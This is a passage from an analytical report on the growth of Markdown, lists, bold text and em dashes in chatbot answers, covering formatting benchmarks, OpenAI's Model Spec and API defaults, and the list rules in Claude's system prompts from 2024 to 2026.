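| DeepSeek V3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
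| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the instruction, eleven models used no Markdown and Claude Haiku 3.5 used 0.9 features per 1,000 words, so models can evidently write without Markdown when asked. But essays are an easy test because they call for little formatting. Even GPT-4.1's rate is less than a sixth of the 2025 average on Chatbot Arena, where headings, bold passages and list items totaled about 41 per 1,000 tokens. A single essay also can't show whether a model would start using Markdown again later in a long conversation.

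Em dashes were harder to remove from some models. In a follow-up with four of the models, Freeburg also prohibited em dashes by name. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 1.6.

Freeburg theorizes that these em dashes are leftover Markdown. Markdown uses hyphens to begin list items and to draw lines between sections, so a model may learn that a dash marks a boundary. When it can't use headings or lists, it falls back on the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation.

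The counts are compatible with this theory but don't establish it. An em dash isn't a Markdown symbol, so a model could keep using it because nobody had asked it to stop. Across the twelve models, those that used more Markdown tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57, but this could be chance in such a small group. Raters who like polished, organised writing could also have encouraged both habits. Freeburg discusses a rival theory that the em dashes come from digitised 19th-century books.

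Freeburg suggests that a better test would be a model family trained on very little Markdown, which should use few em dashes even before tuning. Freeburg knows of no suitable family, but Llama comes fairly close because of Meta's filter. The Llama version with only pre-training used 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight published human essays. This fits the prediction, but the Llama figure is based on four em dashes from one model, and the rates in the human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17. The work comes from a single independent researcher, and larger samples could change many of these figures.

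### One answer on different screens

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and the assistant writes this:

```
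## ☕ Descaling a Kettle

1. **Fill** it halfway with equal parts vinegar and water.
2. **Boil** it, then wait an hour.
3. **Rinse** it twice.
```

A chat window shows this answer with its formatting, as with the boiled-egg answer, while a plain-text field, such as the notes box of a booking form, shows the raw symbols. This answer is easy to follow even with the symbols, but a wide table would become rows of text and vertical bars that no longer line up.

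A screen reader reads a page aloud for blind and partially sighted people. If the app has rendered the Markdown properly, it announces the heading as a heading and the steps as a list of three items, and in a long answer the user can jump from one heading to the next. It usually doesn't announce the bold, but it reads the emoji as "hot beverage", which gets tedious when every heading has one. If the symbols are still raw, the user may hear "star star Fill star star", depending on the punctuation settings.

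When a voice assistant reads an answer aloud, its software can strip out the Markdown symbols, but the listener still can't glance back at step 1 or look up a column heading in a table. A few short sentences joined by "then" and "after that" would work better.

Even an app that renders Markdown can show raw symbols. Markdown marks a block of code with a fence, a line of three backticks, above and below it. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) studies what happens when a model puts a whole document inside such a block and the document itself contains code blocks. The fence that should end the first inner block ends the outer one instead, and the rest of the document appears outside the block with the wrong formatting. A longer outer fence, with four backticks, would usually prevent this.

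Lee and Kang tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 38% of the answers in their main test had the right content but faulty code fences. They designed the prompts to provoke the problem, and a third of the prompts required the model to wrap its whole answer in a block. When the prompt didn't mention wrapping, models still wrapped 37% of their answers, and roughly half of all answers had faulty fences. The rate in everyday chat is probably much lower, because every prompt asked for a Markdown document with code. Some of the faults don't show in a chat window, though they can cause errors in software that extracts the code.

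### Plain answers from OpenAI's API

People use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, which renders Markdown, and through the API, which connects the models to other companies' software. Starting with a December 2024 version of o1, the company's reasoning models avoided Markdown in the API. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* told developers who wanted Markdown to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of their instructions.

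Willison, in *OpenAI reasoning models*, describes finding this default when he asked o3-mini to write a README, the introductory file of a software project. The model used • for its bullets instead of Markdown's hyphens or asterisks, and he first took this for a bug. When he added the phrase, he got proper Markdown. The default had removed the Markdown notation but not the list, so a model can keep organising its answers as lists even when its output is not meant to be rendered. Nikunj Handa of OpenAI agreed that the arrangement was weird and called it temporary.

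GPT-5 answered in plain text by default in the API when it came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a prompt asking for Markdown only where it suits the content, such as code, lists and tables. OpenAI calls such prompts "largely successful" but warns that their effect can fade in a long conversation, in which case developers can repeat the instruction every three to five user messages.

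In the forum thread *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, however, one developer reported that neither the old phrase nor the new prompt worked consistently, and that this was the main obstacle to using GPT-5 in a product. Another restored tables by including a style guide with an example table. A third recommended having the model write plain text and passing it to a second model for formatting.

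One user in the thread posted what appeared to be a hidden instruction from OpenAI. It told the model to avoid heavy formatting unless explicitly requested, because an app might not support it, but it allowed bullet lists. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text in the thread, and models sometimes invent such instructions when asked for them. If the instruction is genuine, it would explain why plain answers could still contain lists.

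Other software relied on the Markdown symbols. A developer whose Microsoft Access display converted Markdown into a styled page started the thread *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response*. The display stopped working properly with GPT-5, and he needed a ten-line system message to restore the formatting. Dartmouth College's chat service no longer returned code and equations in Markdown by default, and the college's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* advised users to add a system prompt.

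A simple switch for Markdown would have spared developers much of this work. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, its written rules for its models, included an "interactive" setting for a similar purpose, but a reply in *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown* says GPT-5 had no such option. These threads can't show how common the problem was, since developers whose apps needed plain text had no reason to complain.

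In 2025 developers had to ask GPT-5 for formatting, but by 2026 OpenAI was advising them on how to limit it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that makes plain paragraphs the default and reserves headings, bold text and lists for answers that need them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown to make answers easy to scan, and it provides a prompt for developers who want more prose.

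The guide gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra formats more than GPT-4o did. But it suggests that the plain style of GPT-5.4's essays did not last. OpenAI still can't know which apps will render Markdown, so rendering doesn't easily explain why formatting returned in the API.

### A benchmark that rewards Markdown

Some researchers treat more Markdown as an improvement. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on what it calls Markdown Awareness, the ability to produce well-structured Markdown without being told to. It used 20,000 prompts in English and Chinese, excluding any likely to get short answers that don't need formatting.

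To score an answer, they first have GPT-4o rewrite it in Markdown to make it "more structured", while keeping the content the same where possible. They convert both versions to HTML, discard the words and keep only the tags that mark headings, lists and other elements. Then they count the edits needed to turn one set of tags into the other:

score = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer version)

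If the longer version has 100 characters and it takes 20 edits to turn one version into the other, the score is 0.8. An answer that GPT-4o leaves unchanged scores 1.

| Model | Markdown Awareness |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o | 0.865 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.569 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.482 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.171 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below a much smaller Llama model, probably because it wrote plainer answers. The method can easily penalise an answer for too little formatting but will rarely penalise one for too much, because the prompt asks GPT-4o to add structure and never to remove it. The scores therefore measure how closely a model's formatting matches what GPT-4o produces under that prompt.

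Human votes were mostly consistent with this idea. People compared two models' answers on a web page, and the scores predicted their choice 84.1% of the time, excluding ties. But the answers came from different models and also differed in content and length, so the votes can't show that the Markdown made them easier to read.

A model can learn this formatting quickly. Fine-tuning Baichuan2 13B on 1,600 answers from the model that voters ranked highest raised its benchmark score from 0.171 to 0.73. A developer that trained for a high score would therefore easily get more formatting, whether or not its users wanted it.

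### Whether rendering explains the growth

The best evidence that rendering matters is that GPT-5's answers in the API were plain, while GPT-5 Chat's answers in ChatGPT were heavily formatted. Rendering can explain why formatting was heavier in one place than another, but not why it increased over time within chat windows.

Those windows already rendered Markdown in 2024. *MDEval*, which tested models from that year, assumes that web chatbots turn the symbols into headings and bold text. Since Markdown was rendered in both years, rendering can't by itself explain why bold text and bullets nearly tripled. Better display of tables might have encouraged developers to use more of them, but showing this would require a dated record of changes to the apps, matched with changes in their answers.

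Rendering could have increased formatting after a delay. If raters saw neatly rendered answers in 2023 and 2024 and preferred them, later models trained on those ratings would have used more formatting. Reward models could then have amplified the preference.

AI judges complicate this account, because they normally receive the raw symbols. Four of the five judges in Soumik's comparison still clearly favoured Markdown over prose. They may have learned this preference from people who had seen rendered answers, or from text in which Markdown accompanies careful writing. A developer that uses AI judges can therefore reward Markdown without anyone seeing it rendered.

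No published study appears to have varied the rendering while keeping the text the same. *MDEval* came close by letting voters switch between the rendered page and the raw Markdown, but they chose the view themselves and the main results don't separate votes by view. A proper test would give raters a formatted and a plain version of the same answer, and randomly show the formatted one either rendered or with its symbols visible. If raters preferred the formatted version only when it was rendered, the display would be responsible, but if they also preferred it with the symbols visible, they would probably be responding to how the answer was organised.

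## OpenAI's written rules and ChatGPT's formatting settings

OpenAI has published rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec since May 2024. The rules on formatting barely changed during 2025, while the amount of formatting in ChatGPT's answers rose and then fell sharply. Those swings must therefore have come from training, the system prompt or other product decisions rather than from the written rules.

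### Formatting in the Model Spec

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) tied formatting to a setting called "interactive". When the setting was on, which was the default, the assistant would use Markdown, write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. When it was off, the assistant would return only the requested content with minimal formatting, so that a program could use the output directly. For example, it would answer a request for Python code with bare code instead of a code block. The setting's definition did not limit how much Markdown an answer should have. OpenAI was still building support for the setting when it published the draft.

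OpenAI (2025) dropped the setting from the February 2025 version. The assistant would now assume it was chatting with a person unless a developer or user signalled otherwise, for example by asking for code with no formatting. A new chapter, "Use appropriate style", had two rules on formatting. One made Markdown the default notation, including headings, bold text and tables. Under the other, bold, italics and lists were to be "used judiciously" to help the user scan an answer, and the assistant was to answer questions directly instead of listing facts.

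Both rules were guidelines, the weakest rank in the Spec. OpenAI's definition, included in a copy of the December 2025 version on the developer site CSDN, lets a model set aside a guideline because of context, such as the user's history, but a user-level rule only when someone explicitly asks. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In the February version, writing Markdown with correct syntax was a user-level rule, so a broken table violated a firmer rule than an unnecessary table did.

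The examples in the February chapter give little guidance on how much formatting to use. One illustrates directness: the assistant should name the capital of France in one sentence instead of writing a paragraph about French culture. None of the chapter's examples for text chat shows an answer that fails because it has too many headings or bullets. The closest example is for voice conversations. A user planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider, and the rejected answer lists seven labelled points. OpenAI objects that it overloads the user with detail. The approved answer mentions a few topics and offers to give a detailed list.

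The chapter has no rule about emojis either, but in its examples, whether an emoji is appropriate depends on the user's tone. A reply with a grinning emoji is unprofessional when the user writes "Hello." and fine when the user writes "yooooooooo".

OpenAI (2025) kept both formatting rules as guidelines in the October 2025 version. That version also had a user-level rule that simple factual questions should get shorter, more conversational answers, which would limit formatting indirectly. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 and otherwise made minor edits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The formatting rules therefore probably stayed much the same.

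GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat both came out while these rules applied. In the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-5 Chat used more formatting than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Chat used far less. The word "judiciously" was evidently vague enough to allow both. GPT-5's default of unformatted text in the API seems to contradict the rule that made Markdown the norm, unless OpenAI had overridden that rule with a hidden instruction.

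On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed most of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's preferences. A model that remembered a user's dislike of lists could then avoid them without a general rule.

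The release note for this update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't list the style rules that OpenAI dropped, so the call for judicious formatting may or may not be among them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and objected to calling the deleted material style, because it included sections such as "Love humanity". That objection hardly applies to rules about bullet points. He also found that guidelines remain weak defaults, so any formatting rule that is still a guideline remains easy to override.

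### From a written rule to an answer

OpenAI planned to use the first draft of its Model Spec as guidelines for the researchers and labellers who create its preference data. As of May 2024 it had not yet used the draft, although parts of the text came from documentation it already used for this purpose. OpenAI was also developing ways for models to learn directly from the Spec.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets the standard that, for a good rule, one person should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another recognises as clearly within the rule or outside it. The rule that formatting should be judicious hardly meets this standard, because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a recipe needs bold ingredients or whether five bullets are too many. If labellers decide such cases by their own tastes, the rule won't do much to counter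 a preference for lists.

OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec with its Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026 and designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. They could catch a model that replies to "Hello" with a table, but a few scenarios can't show how many bullets the average answer has. OpenAI mentions separate tests of personality and style, which could be better suited to measuring that.

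The company acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, and it can't cover every situation. It can also accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. OpenAI doesn't mention formatting as an example, but a reward model that gives higher scores to lists could easily cause this kind of conflict.

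The Spec may also describe how the models already behave as much as it guides them. OpenAI usually aims for it to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead. A rule that stays the same for a year may therefore mean only that nobody at the company saw a need to rewrite it.

The system prompt is a faster way to change a product. In January 2026, OpenAI used what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, more conversational by default. OpenAI also notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory and custom instructions (standing requests that a user can save). The Spec alone therefore doesn't fully explain how ChatGPT formats an answer.

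OpenAI justified detailed public rules in March 2026 by saying that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Its October 2026 revision contains less style guidance, so outsiders have less basis for calling heavy formatting a mistake. The loss is small, however, because the old rule was so vague.

### Updates to ChatGPT's style

OpenAI's release notes seldom mention formatting directly. Since the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, these entries have the most bearing on it:

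| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational default personality; users can adjust emoji use |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Most important information more reliably at the start |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT | More concise, less flattering answers on some plans |
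| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in the API | Fewer output tokens on demanding tasks |

The May update shows that OpenAI thought GPT-5.5 Instant used too many bullets in at least some answers. GPT-5.3 Chat had used less formatting than GPT-4o, so either the bullets had returned by GPT-5.5 or OpenAI had become stricter about them. The note gives no counts, so it is unclear which happened or how large the reduction was. The update applied to the API as well as ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI changed the model itself and not just ChatGPT's system prompt.

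The October change applies to people who aren't signed in and to users of the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it affects only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after a user reaches the message limit. Two people using GPT-6 in ChatGPT can therefore get answers in different styles, so any count of GPT-6's formatting would need to specify the plan. The note doesn't mention lists or emojis. More concise answers would probably contain fewer bullets, but the amount of formatting per word could stay the same.

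The November note is weaker evidence because output tokens can include hidden reasoning, so using fewer of them doesn't necessarily make the answer shorter or plainer. OpenAI's developer guide still describes the original GPT-6 Astra as tending to use lists and tables.

Changing the length of a model's answers can have side effects, and the same may be true of changing its use of lists. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI doesn't explain the connection.

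### Whether a correction lasts

Users can also ask ChatGPT to stop using lists, but some complain that the lists return a few messages later. Under the Spec, this shouldn't happen, because a user's instruction outranks a guideline. When it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that earlier instructions still apply.

In a very long conversation, ChatGPT may drop part of the history because the model can't process all of it, and the user's formatting request could be lost. That can't explain a relapse after three or four messages, but occasional lapses could. If a model followed a ban on lists in 95% of its answers, and each answer were independent of the others, a list would appear at least once in ten answers about 40% of the time. To the user, the model would seem to have forgotten the instruction.

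One contributor to *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5* recommended that developers who want to keep Markdown in answers add a reminder in a system message after every prompt. Such complaints and workarounds show that instructions sometimes fail, but not how often.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, tested the related question of whether models can reliably depart from their default formatting. They first had each model answer 910 questions without any formatting instructions. These default answers show when an instruction requires a correction, since a model that already answers a question without bullets can obey a ban on them by writing as it normally would.

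The models then answered the questions again under 5,000 sets of instructions, each with three formatting requirements. The requirements covered 66 formatting features. One set might forbid bullets, require headings and forbid a closing offer of help, while another set for the same question might forbid bullets but have two different requirements. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checked each requirement, and people reviewed a sample of the cases where the judges disagreed.

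A correction counts as successful only if the model makes it every time it comes up for that question. Suppose a model normally uses bullets and three sets of instructions forbid them. It fails if it uses bullets under even one set. Gao and colleagues calculated success rates for single corrections, pairs and groups of three. A pair or group succeeds only if every correction in it succeeds. The overall score is the average of the three rates.

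Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest overall score:

(80.2% + 63.9% + 50.0%) / 3 = 64.7%

Five of the ten models scored below 50%, and the lowest scored 34.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only OpenAI model in the test, came second on groups of three, with 46.4%.

These figures are lower than the chance of obeying a single instruction, because one lapse is enough to fail. If a correction came up exactly twice and the two results were independent, Kimi's 80.2% would mean a success rate of about 90% each time. The instruction sets are also unusually hard, because Gao and colleagues discarded the candidate sets on which models did best. Nearly every model passed Freeburg's easier test, a single request for plain prose.

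*ReFormBench* also shows that an ordinary instruction-following test can overstate how well a model gives up its formatting habits, because the model gets credit for obeying a ban on lists even when it wouldn't have used one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met all three requirements slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B, in 66.4% of cases compared with 65.5%. But Qwen did better at correcting its own habits, with an overall score of 47.8% compared with 44.8%.

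The benchmark doesn't directly test the complaint about returning lists, because each set of instructions is a new request, while in a chat the user forbids lists once and expects the ban to last. Many of the corrections also involve adding a feature instead of removing one. The results suggest that a correction can succeed under one set of instructions and fail under another, and the same could happen in a conversation as the user makes new requests. The results predate the GPT-6 models, which may be more reliable. Better prompting also helped the small model Qwen3.5-9B, so some failures may depend on how the user words the request.

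### Personal settings and the default

By 22 January 2026, ChatGPT's Personalization menu let people choose a base style and tone, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emojis, headings and lists. ChatGPT saves these preferences, so users don't have to repeat them in every conversation. People who never open the menu get OpenAI's default style.

These controls can override the formatting rules because those rules are only guidelines. OpenAI has committed to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT override a principle above that level, so a user can turn down the emojis but can't use the same menu to switch off a safety rule.

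One view is that the settings respect differences in taste. Caoui estimated that Chatbot Arena's users are divided over emojis. If ChatGPT's users are as divided, letting them choose is the only way to satisfy both groups.

A less favourable view is that the settings don't change formatting for most people, because most never adjust them. OpenAI's release notes don't include usage figures, but suppose 10% of users choose fewer emojis and this halves the number in their answers. If they would otherwise have received as many as everyone else, the total number of emojis in ChatGPT's answers falls by only 5%. Cutting the default number of emojis by a fifth would reduce the total by about 18%, even if the answers to that 10% of users stayed the same.

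A setting can solve the problem for a person who dislikes emojis, but the default matters more for format inflation because it largely determines the average answer. The people who complain most may also be the ones who change their settings, which would leave OpenAI with less pressure to change the default for everyone else.

Fixed preferences also don't suit some kinds of formatting. Caoui found that the appeal of tables depends on the task, so even a user with a clear preference still relies on the model to decide when to use them. OpenAI seems to recognise that settings aren't enough, since it reduced the bullets in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers in May 2026, when users had been able to adjust ChatGPT's style for at least four months.

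## Claude's system prompts on lists and bullets, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has given its models much more specific formatting rules than OpenAI has. By November 2024, it was telling Claude in the system prompt for its apps not to write lists unless the user asked for one. Anthropic kept some form of this rule until September 2026, then relaxed it. The technology writer Breunig (2026) argues in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that the rule had partly backfired, because Claude stopped using bullets but still wrote as if it were making a list.

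### How the rules changed

Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the dated prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps from July 2024 to April 2026. Later prompts have their own pages.

| Date | Claude model | Main instruction on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3 Opus, 3 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet | Use Markdown for code |
| October 2024 | 3.5 Sonnet | Follow spacing rules for headings and lists |
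| November 2024 | 3.5 Sonnet | No lists unless the user asks for one |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | No lists in reports, documents or explanations unless the user asks; no excessive bold |
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | The same, plus as little bold and as few headings as clarity permits |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Lists also acceptable where clarity depends on them |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Similar rules in fewer words |
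| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Lists where they help clarity; no formatting in personal chats |

The July 2024 prompts gave no instructions on lists, headings or emojis, so the models followed the habits they had learned in training. In October, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a long paragraph of Markdown syntax rules, such as putting one space after the number sign in a heading and indenting nested bullets by two spaces per level. These rules help text render correctly but don't limit the amount of formatting.

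A month later, Anthropic told the same model to write in paragraphs unless the user explicitly asked for a list. Any bullet also had to be at least a sentence or two long, which rules out short labelled ones like "Soft yolk: 7 minutes". The prompt kept its syntax rules, including how to indent nested bullets. Anthropic also deleted a sentence asking for the most concise correct answer, so it wasn't just trying to make answers shorter. The Claude 3.5 Haiku prompt dated 22 October 2024 has the same ban, but that entry also mentions a model from 2025, so Anthropic may have added the ban later.

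The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, was milder. It told Claude to avoid lists and, where possible, name a few items in a sentence instead. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic again banned lists outright in reports, documents and explanations, and warned against excessive bold text. It also told Claude not to use emojis unless the user asked for them or had just used one.

In its prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic asked for "the minimum formatting appropriate to make the response clear and readable". In November 2025 it added an exception allowing lists for content with several parts, if a list was essential to express it clearly. But it kept the ban on lists in explanations, and didn't specify which rule applied when an explanation had several parts.

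That month's prompt for Opus 4.5 also required a blank line before every list and after every heading, which Anthropic said was necessary for correct rendering. It attributed the rule about lists to CommonMark, although the CommonMark specification lets a bulleted list follow a paragraph directly. The instruction was gone by 18 January 2026. Anthropic clearly considered how answers would look on screen, but both times it wrote rules about rendering, they covered blank lines and spacing. In its rules on how much formatting to use, Anthropic discouraged lists even though the apps could display them, which is the opposite of what the rendering explanation would predict.

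### What a rule says about past behaviour

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. On that reading, a ban on bullets means Claude used too many. This seems to conflict with the measurements from 2024 and early 2025, in which Claude formatted less than its main rivals.

Claude may have used fewer bullets than ChatGPT but still more than Anthropic wanted. Sun and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often left out bold text and headings but did use plain bullets and numbers. The November 2024 rule for that model supports this explanation, since it covers only bullets and numbered lists.

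Anthropic added the warning about bold with Claude 4 and the one about headings with Sonnet 4.5. In the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, Claude's use of bold and italics rose over the same period from well below GPT-4o's to clearly above it. Anthropic therefore seems to have added rules roughly as the habits appeared. With so few models, the match could be a coincidence, and Anthropic may just have made a short rule more complete.

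Willison's reading does not explain every rule. Claude 4's prompt had a rule against opening an answer by praising the question. Breunig (2025) traces it to a flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released about a month earlier, so Anthropic can add a rule in response to a rival's mistake. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) connects a new ban on lyrics to a lawsuit by music publishers. Anthropic could likewise have restricted bullets partly because it disliked the style of other assistants.

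The emoji rule is another doubtful case. Findeis and colleagues found that the Claude models they tested used emojis about as often as GPT-4o, so there is little sign of a problem particular to Claude. Anthropic dropped the rule from the Fable 5 prompt, perhaps because training had made it unnecessary or because the company no longer objected to a few emojis.

### Where the prompt applies

These prompts apply to Anthropic's own apps but not to the API, where researchers usually test models. The growth that Findeis and colleagues measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably happened in answers written without these instructions. Anthropic was meanwhile extending the restrictions in its apps. A plausible explanation is that training increased formatting and Anthropic used the prompts to limit it. If so, people using the Claude app may have seen much less of the growth,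 which could be checked by counting the formatting in the app's answers.

In its autumn 2025 prompts, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation. When this is a risk, the company can add a reminder to the end of a user's message. The prompts don't include the text of that reminder, so it's unclear whether the reminder covers formatting.

Anthropic doesn't publish all the instructions Claude receives. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published prompt, its reply described further instructions for memory, web search, file creation and other tools. Such an account can be wrong, but leaked tool instructions for Claude 4 also contain material on formatting.

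Those instructions concern artifacts, documents that Claude displays in a window beside the conversation. According to Breunig, Anthropic told Claude 4 to use artifacts for structured content that people would save or follow, such as meal plans and study guides. Some lists may therefore have moved from the chat into artifacts, and a count of formatting in the chat alone would miss them.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

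Anthropic shortened the list rules for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but kept most of their substance. Anthropic's Russian-language documentation page, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the full prompt in English. The prompt for Fable 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026 according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, differs much more.

| Situation | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
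| Content with several parts | Lists if essential for clarity | Lists if they help with clarity |
| Reports, documents, explanations | No lists or excessive bold unless the user asks for a list | No separate rule |
| Simple questions and ordinary conversation | Prose unless the user asks for a list | No separate rule |
| Friendly, personal or emotional chats | No separate rule | No formatting |
| User asks for minimal formatting | No separate rule | Always comply |
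| Length of a bullet | At least one or two sentences | No rule |
| Claude declines a task | No bullets | No bullets |

Under both prompts, users can ask for a list, and Claude should use the minimum formatting needed for clarity. The wording for Fable 5.1 comes from Breunig, who links to a copy of the prompt on GitHub. That copy's passage about overused words matches what Willison quotes from Anthropic's own page, which suggests the copy is accurate.

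The change from "essential" to "help" affects many ordinary answers. If someone asks for the differences between three phone contracts, a list isn't essential, because a reader could follow the comparison in two careful paragraphs, but it would make the prices easier to find. Claude should therefore write paragraphs under the Fable 5 rules but may use a list under the Fable 5.1 rules.

Fable 5.1's prompt also includes a reason for avoiding formatting in personal chats, which is that it makes a conversation feel more formal and professional. A model can apply a reason to cases that a rule doesn't mention. For example, if a user writes about a friend's death, a ban on bullets would still allow a reply made of short labelled paragraphs, but the reason counts against that reply because it would sound like a business memo.

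Breunig writes that the older prompt discouraged bullets without ever stating why. That is true of the ban on bullets in reports and explanations, apart from a general appeal to clarity. But the Fable 5 prompt did include a reason for avoiding bullets when Claude declines a task, which was that the extra care softens the blow.

### Lists without bullets

Breunig considers Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers. He describes their style as "Short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs" and blames it partly on the system prompt. Suppose someone asks whether to repot a houseplant, and Claude would normally answer like this:

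```
- **Roots:** circling the pot means it needs more room
- **Timing:** spring is best
- **New pot:** one size up
```

Claude can follow a ban on bullets and bold by running the same points together, as in "Roots circling the pot: it needs more room. Spring is best. One size up." This has no Markdown, but it's still a list, and it's harder to scan than a bulleted one.

A connected answer takes more work: "If the roots are circling the pot, the plant needs more room. Wait until spring, when it grows fast enough to fill the new soil. Choose a pot only one size larger, because soil without roots stays wet and can make the plant rot." This version explains why spring is best and why a much larger pot would be a mistake.

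A list lets a writer put points next to each other without explaining how they are related, and deleting the bullets doesn't add the explanation. An instruction can therefore remove the formatting without changing the habit that produced it. For example, o3-mini replaced Markdown bullets with • characters, and GPT-4.1 kept its em dashes in plain prose.

A program that measures format inflation by searching for Markdown would find none in either paragraph about the houseplant. If a developer banned bullets and its models wrote compressed fragments instead, their formatting density would fall to zero while their answers became harder to read.

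### How well the diagnosis holds up

Breunig's account is his own judgement, unsupported by counts or a comparison of answers written under different prompts. Anthropic's system prompts had barred lists from reports and explanations since Claude 4, but Breunig's complaint is about Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the ban alone can't explain why the style became a problem with the newer models.

The change might be explained by newer models following instructions more closely. Breunig points to another change in the Fable 5.1 prompt, where Anthropic replaced exact numbers of web searches for easy and hard questions with a request to use as many as needed. He suggests that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally. Such a model could also apply a ban on bullets even where a list would be clearest, while earlier models may have avoided this problem by breaking the rule.

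Training for shorter answers is another possible cause. The published Fable 5 prompt has no general instruction to be concise, although the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 and the Fable 5.1 prompt both do. If Fable 5 was compressing its answers to save words, the cause was probably its training or instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

Anthropic's advice to developers offers some support for this. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party site with notes on prompting Fable 5, developers can ask the model to keep answers short by "being selective about what you include, not by compressing into fragments". The same sample instruction warns against chains of arrows. The app's ban on bullets doesn't apply to the API, which developers use, so the model seems to have written in fragments even without the ban. But developers' own requests for brevity could also have caused the fragments, and the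 notes don't show how common the problem was.

The problem may have continued after the September change. Tabbit, another third-party site, says the guidance for Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to remove mannered prose. Mannered writing isn't necessarily list-like, so this is weak evidence about Breunig's complaint.

Comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the app can't show whether fragmented writing comes from the prompt or the model's training, because Anthropic changed the model and the prompt at the same time. A direct test would give both models the same questions through the API with the old list rules, with the new ones and with neither. Readers who didn't know which model or prompt produced each answer could then judge how well it connected its points. If both models wrote in fragments only under the old rules, the prompt would be the cause. If Fable 5 wrote that way under all three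 conditions, the cause would be its training.

The test would need another condition to show whether giving a reason helps. Anthropic both lifted the ban on lists in explanations and added a reason for avoiding formatting in personal chats. If explanations have improved since, it is more likely because Claude can use lists in them again, since the new reason is about personal chats. The extra condition could keep the old ban and add a sentence about why connected prose is useful.

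### What training could change

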